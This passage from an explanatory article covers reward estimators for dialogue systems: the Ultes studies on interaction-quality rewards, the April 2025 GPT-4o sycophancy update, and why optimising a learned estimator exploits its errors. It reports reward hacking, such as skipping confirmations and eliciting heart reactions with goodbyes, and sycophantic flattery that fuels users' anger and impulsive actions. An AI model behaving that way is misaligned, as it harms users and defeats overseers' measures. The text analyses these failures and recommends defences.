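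With simulated callers, this system completed 54% of dialogues, while the best system with a fixed style completed 29%. But a system that picked its style at random completed 50%, so most of the improvement came from varying the questions and only a little from the IQ estimate.

The study also tested whether estimated IQ could replace a known goal as the basis for the reward. Counting dialogues with a final score of 4 or 5 as successes was right 86% of the time, but it missed 40% of the real successes. Counting only a score of 1 as failure and discarding dialogues that scored 2 or 3 made the labels more accurate but removed 36% of the dialogues.

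In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, trained systems directly on the estimate. The task-success reward, as in the work of Su and colleagues, was 20 points for success minus one point per turn. The new reward for a dialogue of T turns was

5 × (final IQ − 1) − T

The IQ estimator was trained only on bus calls and had no information about the user's goal, so a six-turn dialogue with a final IQ of 4 earns 15 − 6 = 9 points whether the user gets the right hotel or the wrong one. Under the task-success reward, the same dialogue earns 14 points for the right hotel and −6 for the wrong one.

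When the system understood simulated users perfectly, both rewards produced similar success rates in most of the six domains, and the IQ reward produced higher estimated IQ. When the system misunderstood 15% of what users said, training on IQ for hotel bookings in Cambridge raised estimated IQ from 2.69 to 3.21 but lowered task success from 79% to 66%. It also made dialogues shorter. The estimator gives lower scores when the system repeats questions, so the system may have learned to confirm less of what it heard, which would cause more failed tasks when it often mishears.

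In tests with real users, restaurant systems trained on IQ succeeded about as often as those trained on task success. Users were slightly more satisfied with them, and there were fewer repeated questions. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained only two systems with each reward. They suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward to deal with the losses under noise.

Ultes later used the more accurate BiLSTM with attention as the reward. Across five simulated domains with 15% misunderstandings, the average success rate was 91%, compared with 92% for training on task success and 89% for training on the older IQ estimator. Dialogues took 6.5 turns instead of 7.1. A better estimator therefore seems to make a safer reward, but success in San Francisco restaurant searches still fell from 90% to 84%.

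Estimated IQ rose by about 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence that quality improved, because the system had trained on the same estimator that measured the increase. The study had no human users to check the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind involved users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

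OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

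OpenAI found no serious problem in its offline evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just started using as a training reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and flattery then looks like an improvement in a test based on such ratings.

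Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results. It has since called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Why a tested estimator can fail as a reward

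A held-out test measures the estimator's average error on conversations that the current assistant produced. But training the assistant to raise its estimated score can teach it behavior that the estimator overrates.

This happens even when the errors are random. Suppose true quality varies between replies with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator's errors are independent of quality, average zero, and also have a standard deviation of 1. Its predictions then have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If the assistant writes 100 replies and sends the one with the highest prediction, that reply's predicted quality will on average be 3.5 points above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.8 points above it, because about half of the predicted gain is error.

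Quality still improves in this example, but it can fall when the estimator relies on a clue that stops indicating quality once the assistant can control it. In recorded calls, few repeated questions usually means that the system heard the caller correctly. An assistant trained to avoid repeating questions can instead guess what the caller said, and the estimator was trained on too few such calls to penalize them. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot became unreliable in a similar way when the model learned to get them by saying goodbye.

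The main safeguard is to evaluate the trained assistant with a measure that was not part of its reward. For bookings, this can be the booking record. For satisfaction, it can be new ratings from a random sample of users, combined with expert checks for faults that users may like, such as flattery. If the estimate has risen by 0.5 points but user ratings have risen by only 0.1, most of the estimated gain comes from exploiting the estimator's errors, and training should stop.

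A team can also make the reward harder to exploit by adding task success to it and by regularly retraining the estimator on rated conversations with the new assistant. The team should read the highest-scoring conversations as well as the lowest, because exploited errors lead to high scores.

Some problems will still get through, so a team needs to be able to delay or reverse a release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some users. It also committed to blocking releases over concerns about the model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good.
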